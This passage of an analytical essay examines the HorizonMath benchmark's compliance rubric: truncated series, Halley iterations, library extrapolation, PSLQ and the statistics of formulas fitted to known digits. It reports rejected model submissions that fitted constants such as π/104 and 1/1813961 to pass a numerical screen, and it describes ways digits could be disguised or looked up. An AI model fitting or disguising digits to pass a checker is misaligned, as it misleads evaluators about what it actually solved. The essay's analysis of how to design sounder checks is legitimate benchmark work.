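Wang and colleagues call it a three-point Gaussian moment closure, which probably works as follows. The distance is √s, where s is the sum of the squares of the seven coordinates. One can compute the averages of s, s², s³, s⁴ and s⁵ exactly, as fractions. A three-point Gauss rule then replaces the distribution of s with three weighted values that reproduce all five averages, and the answer is the weighted average of their square roots.

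The same recipe applied to the six-dimensional version of the problem gives s values of 0.980, 2.133 and 3.445, with weights 0.255, 0.622 and 0.123. The resulting estimate is 1.38901, and the reference value is 1.38857. That is a good estimate for a calculation with only three square roots, but it is far less accurate than twenty digits.

Wang and colleagues list the seven-dimensional submission among those that had passed an initial numerical screen. A plain three-point rule could not have matched the true value to 20 digits, so either the screen was looser than that or something else was wrong with the comparison. The form of the answer would not have revealed the error. The weights and values in such a rule are algebraic numbers, so the expression is finite and exact and satisfies even a strict definition of closed form, although it does not equal the true value.

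### Solving an equation inside the answer

The problem `kcore_threshold_c3` comes from the theory of random networks. Take n points and join each pair with probability c/n. The 3-core is the largest part of the network in which every point has at least three neighbours within that part. In a very large network, a 3-core suddenly appears when c passes a threshold c₃ ≈ 3.35092. Wang and colleagues take their definition of the threshold from a 1996 paper by Pittel, Spencer and Wormald:

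$$c_3=\min_{\lambda>0}\ \frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)}.$$

At the minimum, the derivative of the fraction is zero. Working this out and multiplying through by e^λ gives

$$e^{\lambda}=1+\lambda+\lambda^2 .$$

The Lambert W function solves equations that set an exponential equal to a linear expression, but this equation contains a square. A solver would have to find another exact expression for λ or for c₃.

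Computing λ is much easier. Let f(x) = eˣ − 1 − x − x², so that λ is the positive number at which f is zero. Newton's method starts from a guess, follows the tangent to the curve down to zero, and takes the point where it lands as the next guess. Close to the solution, this doubles the number of correct digits at each step. Halley's method also takes account of how the curve bends, and triples them:

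$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\frac{2f(x)f'(x)}{2f'(x)^2-f(x)f''(x)} .$$

The rejected submission returns exactly this expression, and the checker objected that the code applied it repeatedly to solve an equation. Starting from x = 2, Halley's method gives:

| Steps | Error in λ | Error in c₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁹ |

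The last column improves even faster because c₃ is a minimum. The curve is flat there, so a small error in λ hardly affects the height. Three steps, each needing one exponential, give almost twice as many correct digits as the numerical check compares.

A model could also write out those three steps without a loop. The result would be one long expression containing whole numbers and exponentials, all permitted ingredients, and it would differ from c₃ only in the 39th decimal place. Rule 3 would still apply because it bans any numerical solver, but the checker would have to recognise Halley's method from the shape of the formula.

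### Cutting off S₅

The nth term of the central binomial sum S₅ is $1/\bigl(n^5\binom{2n}{n}\bigr)$. Each term is less than a quarter of the one before. The ratio is about a fifth around the 24th term and approaches a quarter as n grows.

To see how many terms are enough for twenty decimals, suppose that the code stops after 24. The first term it leaves out is

$$a_{25}=\frac{1}{25^5\binom{50}{25}}=\frac{1}{9{,}765{,}625\times126{,}410{,}606{,}437{,}752}\approx8.10\times10^{-22}.$$

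Since each later term is less than a quarter of its predecessor, everything left out adds up to less than

$$a_{25}\Bigl(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots\Bigr)=\tfrac43\,a_{25}\approx1.08\times10^{-21}.$$

Adding up the missing terms themselves gives 1.03 × 10⁻²¹. The two values compare as follows:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| First 24 terms | 0.50542947468351924164142… |
| S₅ | 0.50542947468351924164245… |

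They agree in the first twenty decimals. With 23 terms the error is 4.9 × 10⁻²¹, which changes the twentieth decimal from 4 to 3, although the two numbers still round to the same value. About 150 terms would give a hundred decimals.

The code for this is a one-line loop, but its output shows only the size of S₅. *Central Binomial Sums, Multiple Clausen Values and Zeta Values* (Borwein, Broadhurst and Kamnitzer, 2001) gives the exact value 17ζ(4)/36 for the corresponding sum with fourth powers. Truncating that series would give 0.511097…, which doesn't reveal the fraction 17/36 or the connection with the zeta function.

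### Loops that give exact answers

Rule 2 does not ban loops as such. It permits a finite sum or product whose length depends on a whole number in the input, as long as the code constructs the exact answer. Some formulas really do have this form. The Bessel function K, for instance, satisfies

$$K_{n+1/2}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2x}}\;e^{-x}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{(n+k)!}{k!\,(n-k)!\,(2x)^k}$$

for every whole number n ≥ 0. For n = 2 the sum is 1 + 3/x + 3/x², and nothing is missing from it. In Python, both this sum and the first 24 terms of S₅ would be a `for` loop over a range. The difference is in what comes after the loop stops. The terms after the 24th in S₅ are tiny, but there are infinitely many of them and none is zero. The Bessel sum has no further terms.

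The length of a loop is therefore a poor guide on its own to whether a formula is exact. For the eigenvalues λₙ(c) of the angular prolate spheroidal equation, Wang and colleagues want a formula that works for every whole number n ≥ 0 and every real c ≥ 0. An exact answer might contain a sum with n terms. But people usually compute these eigenvalues by truncating an infinite matrix, and a submission could use a matrix with n + 50 rows. Its size would depend only on an input integer, as in the Bessel formula, but it would still be a truncation because the omitted rows affect the answer. To apply rule 2 correctly, the checker has to work out mathematically whether the formula is exact.

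Other cases are easier to spot because the code stops based on the size of the terms. Rule 2 bans stopping conditions that depend on the precision. The rejected submission for `photokinetic_bimolecular_rate_law` had a similar loop, which added up values of the exponential integral Ei. It also used Newton's method to invert an implicit equation, so it broke both rules 2 and 3.

### Letting the library finish the series

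S₅ is unusually convenient, because many series converge too slowly to give twenty digits in practice by adding up terms. For example, the series ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … has a remaining error of about 1/(2N²) after N terms, so twenty decimals would take about ten billion terms.

The mpmath function `nsum` avoids most of this work by extrapolation, estimating the limit from how the partial sums approach it. The simplest version needs only two partial sums. For ζ(3), ten terms of the series give 1.197532 and twenty give 1.200868. Doubling the number of terms divides the error by about four, so multiplying the second sum by four, subtracting the first, and dividing by three cancels most of the error. The result is 1.201980, against a true value of 1.202057. Its error is about fifteen times smaller than that of the twenty-term sum, without computing any more terms.

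Repeating this idea with more partial sums removes more of the error. According to mpmath's *Sums, products, limits and extrapolation*, `nsum` tries two extrapolation methods by default, first after 10 terms, then after 20, 30 and so on. It uses at most ten terms per digit of working precision, or 500 terms at 50 digits. At that precision, its value for ζ(3) matches the built-in zeta function in every digit.

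Extrapolation also works on sums with no known formula. One of mpmath's examples is

$$\frac1{\ln2}-\frac1{\ln3}+\frac1{\ln4}-\cdots\approx0.924299897222938855959570181\ldots$$

The series' terms shrink so slowly that the first one below 10⁻²⁰ has an index with more than 10¹⁹ digits. A single call to `nsum` still computes the sum to about 30 digits. A companion function, `limit`, computes γ to 30 digits directly from its definition as a limit.

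The `nsum` submission that Wang and colleagues print was for `thermal_boson_function_jb`, an integral from the physics of hot gases of bosons. It returned

$$-y\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{K_2(na)}{n^2},$$

with `nsum` evaluating the series. This answer contains more mathematics than a call to `quad`. To get there, one has to expand a logarithm in the integral and recognise that each piece integrates to a Bessel function. The new form is also useful, because K₂(na) falls off roughly like e⁻ⁿᵃ. If a is 1, about forty terms are enough for twenty digits. But the expansion is a standard one and an infinite series remains, so the model has replaced one unevaluated expression with another.

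### Approximations inside mpmath

All four rules may seem arbitrary, because they let a model call a library routine that approximates a value but reject its submission if it writes a similar routine itself. A computer cannot hold ζ(3) or Γ(1/4) exactly, so when a submission calls the zeta or gamma function, mpmath sums a series or uses some other approximation until it has enough digits. Its routine for the Lambert W function uses Halley's method.

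Under the rubric, the checker should judge the mathematical expression that the code represents and ignore the library's internals. For example, the integral of e⁻ˣ/(1 + x/10) from zero to infinity equals 10e¹⁰E₁(10), where E₁ is the exponential integral. In mpmath, one can compute the number by passing the integral to `quad` or by calling the function for E₁. Both calls approximate, but only the second corresponds to a formula that the question did not already contain.

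This answer works well for truncated series, fixed quadrature rules and a fixed number of Halley steps. In each case the code defines a number close to the target but not equal to it. If the builders raised the precision from 100 digits to 1,000, a call to Γ(1/4) would return more correct digits, but the 24-term sum would only give more digits of its own value, which differs from S₅.

The principle about library internals is less convincing for `nsum`. Suppose a correct answer includes ζ(3), and one model writes `zeta(3)` while another writes `nsum` of 1/k³ from 1 to infinity. The two expressions are equal by definition, and both calls return the same 50 digits. A checker that considered only the mathematical expression would have to treat them alike. Rule 5 still bans the second, so the principle cannot be the whole justification.

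A better justification is that a named function connects the answer to other results. Mathematicians know a great deal about ζ(3), so a formula that contains it relates the target to other quantities that involve ζ(3). On that view, an `nsum` call is harmless if a permitted function can replace it. This test allows the series for ζ(3) but excludes the sum of (−1)ⁿ/ln n, which has no known closed form, and the boson series, unless someone finds a function for it. The test also applies to equations, where W(1) can replace a numerical solution of xeˣ = 1 but the threshold c₃ has no known replacement.

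The rubric has no such test, so rule 5 can reject good answers. A model might find the known formula for S₅, with its Clausen value and products of zeta values, and write ζ(5) as an `nsum` call. The answer would be correct and complete, but it would fail under a literal reading of the rule. A checker that looks only for the name `nsum` could make a worse mistake, since `nsum` also accepts finite ranges. Given 1/k for k from 1 to 6, mpmath adds the six fractions without extrapolating and returns 2.45, the exact sum.

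## Fitting a formula to known digits

Digit fitting starts from the target's known digits, unlike quadrature calls and truncated series, which compute the target from its definition. The resulting formula can look just like a closed form because it may contain only fractions, square roots and familiar constants. Rules 6 and 8 of HorizonMath's rubric are meant to exclude such answers. Applying them sensibly requires knowing how often a wrong formula matches the right digits by accident.

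### Accidental matches

Suppose a model can choose among N formulas whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fraction 10⁻ᵈ of that range has the same first d decimals as a given number, so about N × 10⁻ᵈ of the formulas will match that number by chance. With a million formulas and five decimals, about ten will match. To expect even one match to twenty decimals, the model needs about 10²⁰ formulas, and a family that large needs adjustable numbers with about twenty digits in total. A fitted formula therefore needs roughly as many adjustable digits as it matches.

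The constant I₀, which the short statement of the problem gives as 1.77425, shows this on a small scale. Between 1 and 2 there are about 0.3q² fractions with denominators up to q, so the model can expect to hit a window of width 10⁻⁵ once q reaches about 570. In fact 536 is enough:

$$\frac{951}{536}=1.774254\ldots,\qquad I_0=1.774250\ldots$$

The fraction uses six digits to match the six digits of 1.77425, and it is wrong at the next one.

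GPT-5.4 Pro's formula is

$$I_0=\frac{\Gamma(\frac14)^2}{8\sqrt\pi}+\frac{\Gamma(\frac34)^2}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

Its coefficients are 1/8 and 1, and Wang and colleagues report that it matches their computed value to 140 digits. To estimate the chance of an accidental match, suppose the model had tried every pair of coefficients, positive or negative, with numerators and denominators up to 8. There are 86 such fractions, which give 7,396 formulas. Trying a thousand other pairs of constants in place of the two gamma terms would bring the total to about 7 million. Several dozen of those might agree with I₀ to five decimals by accident, so the model could not have identified the right one from the displayed digits alone. At twenty decimals, the expected number of accidental matches is less than one trillionth, and at 140 it is negligible.

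### Where the formula for I₀ comes from

Bohle's proof of the formula starts from Takahashi's double integral. Wang and colleagues give a different derivation, which starts from the single integral and goes roughly as follows.

1. Landen's transformation, a classical identity, merges the two elliptic integrals into one: 2E(t²) − (1 − t²)K(t²) = (1 + t)E(4t/(1 + t)²). Put z = t² and then s = (1 − t)/(1 + t), and write A(s) for E(1 − s²). The integral becomes

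$$I_0=\frac{8\sqrt2}{\pi}\int_0^1 A(s)\,\frac{1-s^2}{(1+s^2)^3}\,ds .$$

2. Next, E gives way to K. Write B(s) for K(1 − s²). The product of A − B and s/(1 + s²)² is zero at both ends of the range, so its derivative integrates to zero. Working out that derivative turns the integral with A into one with B:

$$I_0=\frac{4\sqrt2}{\pi}\int_0^1 B(s)\,\frac{1-3s^2}{(1+s^2)^3}\,ds .$$

3. The integral with B is, up to a constant, the second derivative at k = 1 of a simpler one:

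$$F(k)=\int_0^1 B(s)\,\frac{k}{s^2+k^2}\,ds .$$

The simpler integral has a known value, (π/2)√m K(m) with m = 1/(1 + k²), and I₀ is 2√2/π times F″(1).

4. Differentiating twice and setting k = 1 leaves I₀ = 2E(½) − ½K(½).

5. Legendre's relation links E and K at ½ by 2EK − K² = π/2. Using it to remove E gives

$$I_0=\frac{K(\frac12)}2+\frac{\pi}{2K(\frac12)} ,$$

and since K(½) = Γ(¼)²/(4√π), the gamma formula follows.

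The derivation also explains the coefficients. For example, the 1/8 is half of the 1/4 in the formula for K(½). No such argument leads to 951/536.

### Integer relations

A model doesn't have to search for formulas by trial and error. An integer relation between some numbers x₁, …, xₙ is a set of whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, not all zero, with

$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\cdots+a_nx_n=0 .$$

If one of the x's is the target and the others are known constants, solving for the target gives a formula. For two numbers, Euclid's algorithm finds such relations. Applied to I₀ and 1, it produces the fractions 16/9, 55/31 and 1006/567 in turn. (The last of these happens to be right to seven decimals, which is better than one would expect from its size.)

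For longer lists, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Problems in Experimental Mathematics*, recommend Helaman Ferguson's PSLQ algorithm. It either finds a relation or shows that none exists with coefficients below a certain size. Its best-known result is a 1995 series for π that can be used to compute binary digits from any position without computing the earlier ones.

PSLQ can find false relations as easily as true ones if it has too few digits. For a target and three constants known to d decimal places, with integer coefficients up to size M, there are about M⁴ possible sums, ignoring signs. These are spread over a range about M wide, so each unit of the range contains about M³ sums, of which about M³ × 10⁻ᵈ lie within 10⁻ᵈ of zero. The first accidental relation should therefore appear when M³ reaches about 10ᵈ.

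The usual rule of thumb is stricter. Bailey and colleagues say that if the coefficients have size 10ᵏ, the solver needs at least kn digits for a relation among n numbers. The difference arises because multiplying the target by a coefficient also multiplies its rounding error. With coefficients of size M, any sum below about M × 10⁻ᵈ could really be zero, so there are M times as many accidents. The two estimates for four numbers are:

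| Digits known | Coefficients at which M³ = 10ᵈ | Coefficients at the limit of the kn rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 18 |
| 20 | 4.6 million | 100,000 |

So coefficients below 50 are enough to fit five digits. Here is a false relation for I₀, using 1, π and e as the three constants:

$$20\,I_0\approx37-10\pi+11e,\qquad \frac{37-10\pi+11e}{20}=1.7742587\ldots$$

Like the fraction, it reproduces 1.77425 and fails at the next digit. To match twenty digits, a formula of the same kind would need coefficients of five to seven digits each, which are much easier to spot.

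Computing more digits normally shows whether a formula matches a number only by coincidence. In 1993 Enrico Au-Yeung, an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo, added up 500,000 terms of a series and noticed that the total, 4.59987…, was close to 17π⁴/360. He had only five or six correct digits. Jonathan Borwein suspected a coincidence and rewrote the series as an integral that he could compute more precisely. The formula held to more than 30 digits. It later turned out to follow from a result that De Doelder had proved in 1991.

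HorizonMath leaves out classes of problem that PSLQ can solve by itself, but a model may still use PSLQ in its search for an answer.

### What the rubric counts as a fit

Rule 8 bans "arbitrary-looking coefficients, denominators, exponents, or successive tiny correction terms" if they seem reverse-engineered from the target's digits. One of its examples is a correction with a q¹² term and a q¹⁸ term. If q were e^(−π) ≈ 0.043, q¹² would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ and q¹⁸ about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Terms this small would change only the digits after the fifteenth decimal place.

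The rule also exempts any "structural conjecture" supported by small integers, simple fractions, symmetries, related known constants or a uniform formula. The compliance checker may not reject an answer just because it is unproven or unfamiliar, and it has to name the concrete feature that suggests fitting. Without the exemption, rule 8 could exclude the unproved formulas that the benchmark is meant to collect.

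Another of the rule's warning signs, √30261/26, has a longer history. A self-avoiding walk is a path on a grid that never visits the same point twice, and the number of such walks with n steps grows roughly like μⁿ. On a honeycomb grid μ is exactly √(2 + √2), which Nienhuis conjectured in 1982 and Duminil-Copin and Smirnov proved thirty years later. Nobody knows the exact value for the square grid. According to Jacobsen, Scullard and Guttmann (2016), in *On the growth constant for square-lattice self-avoiding walks*, Guttmann searched in the 1980s for a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that had μ as a root. From a six-digit estimate he found

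$$13t^4-7t^2-581=0,\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{7+\sqrt{30261}}{26}}=2.63815853034\ldots$$

OEIS, the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, writes this root as the square root of 7/26 + √30261/26, which contains the rubric's example exactly.

At six digits, a match with coefficients this small was no better than chance. The polynomials at⁴ + bt² + c with a between 1 and 13 and b between −7 and 7 allow 195 choices of a and b. For each choice, a match requires a whole number c that puts the root within the error of the estimate. Adding up the chances gives almost exactly one expected match. Jensen and Guttmann (1999) report in *Self-avoiding polygons on the square lattice* that the matching polynomial was the only one they could find with "small" coefficients, which is consistent with that expectation.

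Jensen and Guttmann later had an estimate with four more digits than the one behind the original fit, and they describe its agreement with the polynomial as "astonishingly good". They still used the root only as an approximation, because the polynomial's other roots should also show up in the series that counts the walks, and the data contained no sign of them.

In 2016 Jacobsen and colleagues obtained μ = 2.63815853032790, with an uncertainty of 3 in the last digit. The conjecture failed because the root differs from this value in the twelfth digit, by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. By the count above, the chance that any of those polynomials would come so close is about three in a million, so the fit was an unlikely coincidence. OEIS's *Decimal expansion of the connective constant of the square lattice* now cross-references the root as an approximation.

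HorizonMath includes this problem, and its reference value has enough digits for the numerical check to reject the old conjecture without rule 8. The example is also awkward for a rule based on how a formula looks, because 30261 seems arbitrary but equals 7² + 4 × 13 × 581, and the polynomial looks much tidier than its root.

### Two rejected submissions

Two of the rejected answers that Wang and colleagues print are fits of a simpler kind. One is for W₄, the lattice integral with a known hypergeometric and gamma expression:

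$$\tfrac14\;{}_4F_3\bigl(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12;\,1,1,1;\,1\bigr)+\frac{\pi}{104}=0.3098667184\ldots,\qquad W_4=0.3098667804\ldots$$

Setting the parameter that the code calls h to ½ gives these digits. The hypergeometric term alone comes to 0.27966, and the model made up the remaining 0.03021 with π/104. Near n = 104, consecutive values of π/n are about 0.00029 apart, so one of them lands in a given window of width 10⁻⁵ about once in 29 tries. Each different constant or leading term gives another try. This fit is closer than that window requires, agreeing to seven decimals. An exact match would need n = 103.9998, and a number falls that close to a whole number about once in 2,300 tries. A model that can run code can easily test that many combinations.

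The other submission is for the six-dimensional box integral, the average distance from a corner of the cube to a random point:

$$E+\frac{11}{146}\,(K-E)+\frac{L}{1813961}.$$

Here E and K are presumably the elliptic integrals at ½, and L is ln(1 + √2). With these values, the formula comes within 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the target:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| E alone | 1.350643881… |
| With 11/146 | 1.388573598… |
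| With 1/1813961 as well | 1.388574084457065… |
| Reference value | 1.388574084457348… |

The five digits of 11/146 make the formula match five decimals, and the seven digits of 1813961 add seven more. Twelve free digits therefore match twelve decimals, as the counting argument predicts. Because the formula matches no more decimals than its free digits explain, the agreement is not evidence for it.

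Both submissions had passed the initial numerical screen, as had the three-point quadrature answer for the seven-dimensional cube, but both would fail a comparison to twenty digits.

### Digits in disguise

A model can also store the digits directly in its answer instead of fitting a formula to them. Rule 6 bans returning a long decimal, such as ζ(3) written out to 38 places. It also bans less obvious ways of encoding the digits: a fraction whose denominator is a power of ten, an enormous unexplained integer or its factorisation, a continued fraction, and a high-degree algebraic number. All of these are exact expressions, so exactness alone is not enough under the rule.

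A continued fraction is a good hiding place because every number in it can be small. For I₀ it begins

$$I_0=1+\cfrac{1}{1+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{18+\cdots}}}}}$$

Stopping the continued fraction at 18 gives 1006/567 again. For a typical number, each further level adds about one correct decimal digit, so about twenty levels would be enough to pass a twenty-digit check.

A polynomial can hide digits even better. There are 3⁴³ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ polynomials of degree at most 42 whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, which is enough to expect one with a root that agrees with I₀ to about twenty digits. Similarly, sixteen known constants with whole-number coefficients from −9 to 9 give 19¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ possible sums. Rule 8's exemption for "small integers" would be a mistake if the checker looked at each coefficient separately, because many small coefficients together provide enough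 freedom to match a long string of digits.

### True formulas with ugly coefficients

The opposite mistake is to reject a correct formula because of its coefficients. One of the challenge problems that Bailey and colleagues discuss is the sum

$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\bigl(1-\frac12+\cdots\pm\frac1k\bigr)^2}{(k+1)^3}\approx0.156167 .$$

They computed it to about a hundred digits, gave PSLQ eleven candidate constants, and obtained

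$$C=4\,\mathrm{Li}_5(\tfrac12)-\tfrac1{30}\ln^5 2-\tfrac{17}{32}\zeta(5)-\tfrac{11}{720}\pi^4\ln2+\tfrac74\zeta(3)\ln^22+\tfrac1{18}\pi^2\ln^32-\tfrac18\pi^2\zeta(3).$$

Mathematicians have since proved this formula in several ways. To someone without the background, 11/720 might look no more plausible than 11/146. Written with whole numbers, the relation has coefficients up to 5,760. Among twelve numbers, false relations with coefficients of only about 66 can match to twenty digits, so a twenty-digit match would be no evidence for this formula. By the rule of thumb, a meaningful match would need about 46 digits.

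The formula's structure gives a reason to trust it, which the checker could take into account. If π and ln 2 count as degree 1, ζ(3) as degree 3, and ζ(5) and Li₅(½) as degree 5, then every term has total degree 5. Bailey and colleagues give this pattern as a hint. Rule 8 accepts symmetries and related constants as support, so it should cover a case like this. But the checker has to recognise the pattern, and a model's answer doesn't always come with an explanation.

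A more extreme example comes from chaos theory. Repeating the step x → rx(1 − x) makes x settle into a cycle, and as r increases the cycle keeps doubling in length. Let B₄ be the value of r at which it goes from eight steps to sixteen. Bailey and colleagues describe how researchers computed α = −B₄(B₄ − 2) to more than 10,000 digits and then found a polynomial of degree 120 with α as a root. Its largest coefficient is 257³⁰, which has 73 digits. A large symbolic computation later confirmed that the polynomial is correct, although under rule 6 a high-degree algebraic number with enormous coefficients is a typical disguise for stored digits. The coefficients fall steadily from 257³⁰ to 1, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from a polynomial merely fitted to the digits.

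Small coefficients don't guarantee that a formula is correct, either. Wang and colleagues print part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning on a problem about the volume associated with a knot. The model tries several combinations of Clausen values, such as 4Cl₂(π/3) − 3Cl₂(π/7), and compares each with the approximate volume. None fits, and it submits a guess. If a wrong combination had matched the displayed digits, its coefficients would not have looked suspicious, and only the comparison with more digits would have revealed the error.

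### Counting symbols instead of judging looks

The amount of freedom matters more than the appearance of any one coefficient. A program might be able to measure that freedom by description length, the amount of information needed to write a formula down in some fixed notation.

Suppose the notation has 32 symbols, covering the ten digits, the permitted constants, the usual operations and the most common functions. Then there are at most 32ᴸ formulas with L symbols, and the expected number of accidental matches to d decimals is about 32ᴸ × 10⁻ᵈ. Each symbol is worth about 1.5 decimal digits. A formula deserves credit only for the digits it matches beyond that cost. A rough count for the formulas in this section gives:

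| Formula | Symbols | Cost in digits | Decimals matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 951/536 for I₀ | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Fit with π/104 for W₄ | 27 | 41 | 7 |
| Fit with 11/146 and 1/1813961 | 35 | 53 | 12 |
| Gamma formula for I₀ | 21 | 32 | 140 |

The three fits take far more digits to write down than they match, while the accepted formula matches over a hundred more digits than it takes to write down. This comparison also handles the hard cases better than judging a formula by its looks. The count for the sum of sixteen constants would include all sixteen coefficients. The polynomial for α would be accepted, because its 121 coefficients need at most about 8,800 digits and the data contain 10,000 or more.

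But the gamma formula would also fail at twenty digits, because it takes the equivalent of 32 digits to write down. That figure is high partly because the notation is wasteful. Most strings of 21 symbols are nonsense, and many of the rest are different ways of writing the same number. The earlier count for I₀, which allowed a thousand pairs of constants with simple fractions in front, put the same formula at only about seven digits. Both counts are defensible, but a twenty-digit match would pass under the seven-digit count and fail under the 32-digit one.

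A formula's length also depends on which symbols the notation includes. Au-Yeung's formula is 17π⁴/360 in terms of π but 17ζ(4)/4 in terms of the zeta function, and the second version is shorter by three symbols, or about 4.5 digits. A notation with a symbol for every function in mpmath would make each symbol count for more digits, while one without the zeta function would penalise many correct answers in number theory. A symbol count therefore still requires judgement, but in designing the notation rather than in assessing each answer.

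That is still an improvement in some respects. The builders could publish the notation in advance, apply it identically to every model, and let anyone repeat the calculation. They could also use the symbol count only to clear answers under rule 8, not to reject them. An answer that matches fifty more digits than its formula takes to write would pass, however strange its coefficients, and the checker would have to consider only the remaining answers. Some reference values are too short for this, since ten known digits cannot support a formula that takes fifteen to write. A symbol count also would not catch restatements, which can be very short and match every digit.

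### False identities that hold to thousands of digits

All these counts assume that wrong formulas miss the target at random. Some wrong formulas come close for a reason. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, collected identities that look true to any ordinary computation and are false. The following example is theirs:

$$\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}10^{-(k/100)^2}\;\overset{?}{=}\;100\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\ln10}}\approx116.8 .$$

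The two sides agree to more than 18,000 decimal places but are not equal. Weisstein, in *High-Precision Fraud*, gives the difference as about 1.38 × 10⁻¹⁸⁶¹³.

The explanation is related to quadrature. The area under the curve 10^(−x²), over the whole line, is exactly √(π/ln 10). Adding up the heights of the curve at points 1/100 apart and dividing by 100 gives an approximation to that area. For a smooth bell-shaped curve, evenly spaced points are extraordinarily accurate, for much the same reason that tanh-sinh quadrature works so well. A formula called Poisson summation gives the error exactly, as another series, and its leading term is

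$$200\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\ln10}}\;e^{-10^4\pi^2/\ln10}\approx1.38\times10^{-18613}.$$

If a benchmark asked for a closed form of this sum, the answer 100√(π/ln 10) would pass a comparison to twenty or even ten thousand digits. It uses only permitted constants and operations, its one coefficient is a round number, and its symbol count is equivalent to about 15 digits. The checker could not reject it under any of the rubric's eight rules. *Dubious Identities* (2023) gives a variation on another of the Borweins' sums in which the error stays below 10⁻¹³⁶⁴⁴⁰ for every value of a parameter above ½.

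These examples are rare and were chosen to deceive, so they don't make it likely that a short formula with a hundred matching digits is wrong. But they show that no fixed number of matching digits can replace a proof, which is why Wang and colleagues call the closed forms they accept conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems stated in Lean, quotes that description when explaining how its own test differs. It counts a problem as solved only when a program accepts a formal proof.

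## How many digits to show and how many to check

A formula fitted to a few digits almost always gets the later ones wrong. Benchmark builders can therefore discourage digit fitting by showing the model a few digits and checking its answer against many more. Wang and colleagues show at most five significant figures in a HorizonMath prompt, while the numerical check normally compares 20 digits.

For the fifth Airy moment, the model sees 0.0013493 and has to match 0.0013493589835177305394. If it had no other source of digits, a formula tuned to the first five would also match the next fifteen about once in 10¹⁵ tries. ("Digits" here has to mean significant figures, at least for the resultant of T₃₀ and P₂₀. That number is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴⁶, and the reference value does not even reach the decimal point.)

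### Two uses of five figures

Showing no digits would better prevent fitting, but Wang and colleagues want models to have the rough estimate that a mathematician would have. Two excerpts from DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning show what a model does with the digits.

In the first, the model works on the fourth Airy moment. It has reduced the moment to J/(6π⁴), where J = (π²/4) ln 3, and simplifies this to ln 3/(24π²). It then divides 1.0986 by 236.87, gets about 0.004638, and compares the result with the 0.0046380 in the prompt. It writes "That confirms it perfectly!" and submits the formula, which is correct.

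The second excerpt comes from the knot-volume problem mentioned earlier, which concerns a knot called 7₂. Mathematicians can give the space around this knot a hyperbolic geometry in which its volume is finite, about 3.3317. The model's guesses use the Clausen function Cl₂(θ), the sum of sin(nθ)/n² over all n ≥ 1. The model's mental arithmetic is rough:

| Combination | Model's estimate | Actual value |
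|---|---|---|
| 4Cl₂(π/3) − 3Cl₂(π/7) | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| 3Cl₂(π/3) + ½Cl₂(π/7) | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| 2Cl₂(π/3) + 2Cl₂(π/5) | 4.03 | 3.88 |
| 2Cl₂(π/3) + 2Cl₂(π/7) + 2Cl₂(2π/7) | none given | 5.66 |

The last row shows the answer the model submitted after writing "I'm going to fail." A single displayed digit was enough to rule that answer out.

Five matching figures would have been stronger evidence for the Airy formula than for the knot. The Airy formula came from a derivation, so the comparison only had to catch slips such as a lost factor of 2 or π. Even if a hundred such slips were plausible, the chance that one of them would agree to five figures is well under one per cent. For the knot, the model could have tried thousands of combinations, and some of them would have matched by accident.

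Showing ten figures would make a search more useful. Of the candidate formulas counted earlier for I₀, probably none would match ten decimals by chance, so a model could single out the right formula without deriving it. This may not be bad, since the benchmark is meant to collect true formulas however a model finds them. The five-figure rule hinders honest experimental mathematics as well as digit fitting.

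The digits shown in a prompt also have to be correct. In the April 2026 data file, the prompt for another knot, 6₃, gives its volume as approximately 5.7760, while the reference value begins 5.6930. A model that derived the correct formula and checked it against the displayed digits, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did with the Airy moment, would have rejected it.

### Where a model can get the other digits

The remaining fifteen digits are not really hidden, since a model with a code tool can compute most targets from their definitions.

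One of the rejected submissions suggests that models obtain more digits than the problem shows. Its fit for the six-dimensional box integral has the denominator 1813961, which no one could choose from five significant figures, so the model must have computed more digits or found them somewhere.

The five-figure rule affects some models more than others, since Wang and colleagues mention a code tool only for OpenAI's models. A model without a code tool has to rely on the displayed digits and the arithmetic it can do in its reasoning, which was accurate to about two figures in the knot example.

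Looking the digits up is easier still. Wang and colleagues publish reference values on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and most constants are given to about 100 digits. Even the March 2026 project page gives its example, the fifth Airy moment, as 0.001349358983, which has twice as many figures as the number in the prompt.

A model with web search could find any of these, and a later model might have been trained on them. The claim that HorizonMath is immune to contamination holds for the missing formulas but not for their digits.

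### What secrecy would gain

Withholding the reference values would help little even for constants that are hard to compute, such as the growth rate of self-avoiding walks, because those values come from published papers.

Publishing the reference values lets outsiders check the benchmark as well as the models. Anyone who compares the prompt for the 6₃ knot with its reference value can see that they disagree. Another entry asks for a Feynman integral called the four-loop banana diagram. According to its source note, the cited paper's formula has a factor of 16 in front, which the reference value leaves out. A solver who used the paper's convention would be off by that factor, and without the published value nobody outside the project could tell why.

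Other builders have also chosen openness. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents work on open mathematical problems and can download the programs that score them. The organisers revise a scoring program when agents expose a flaw in it. Openness is less risky for them, however, because an agent that runs the scoring program itself must still construct the required object, whereas a copied reference value is enough to pass a numerical check.

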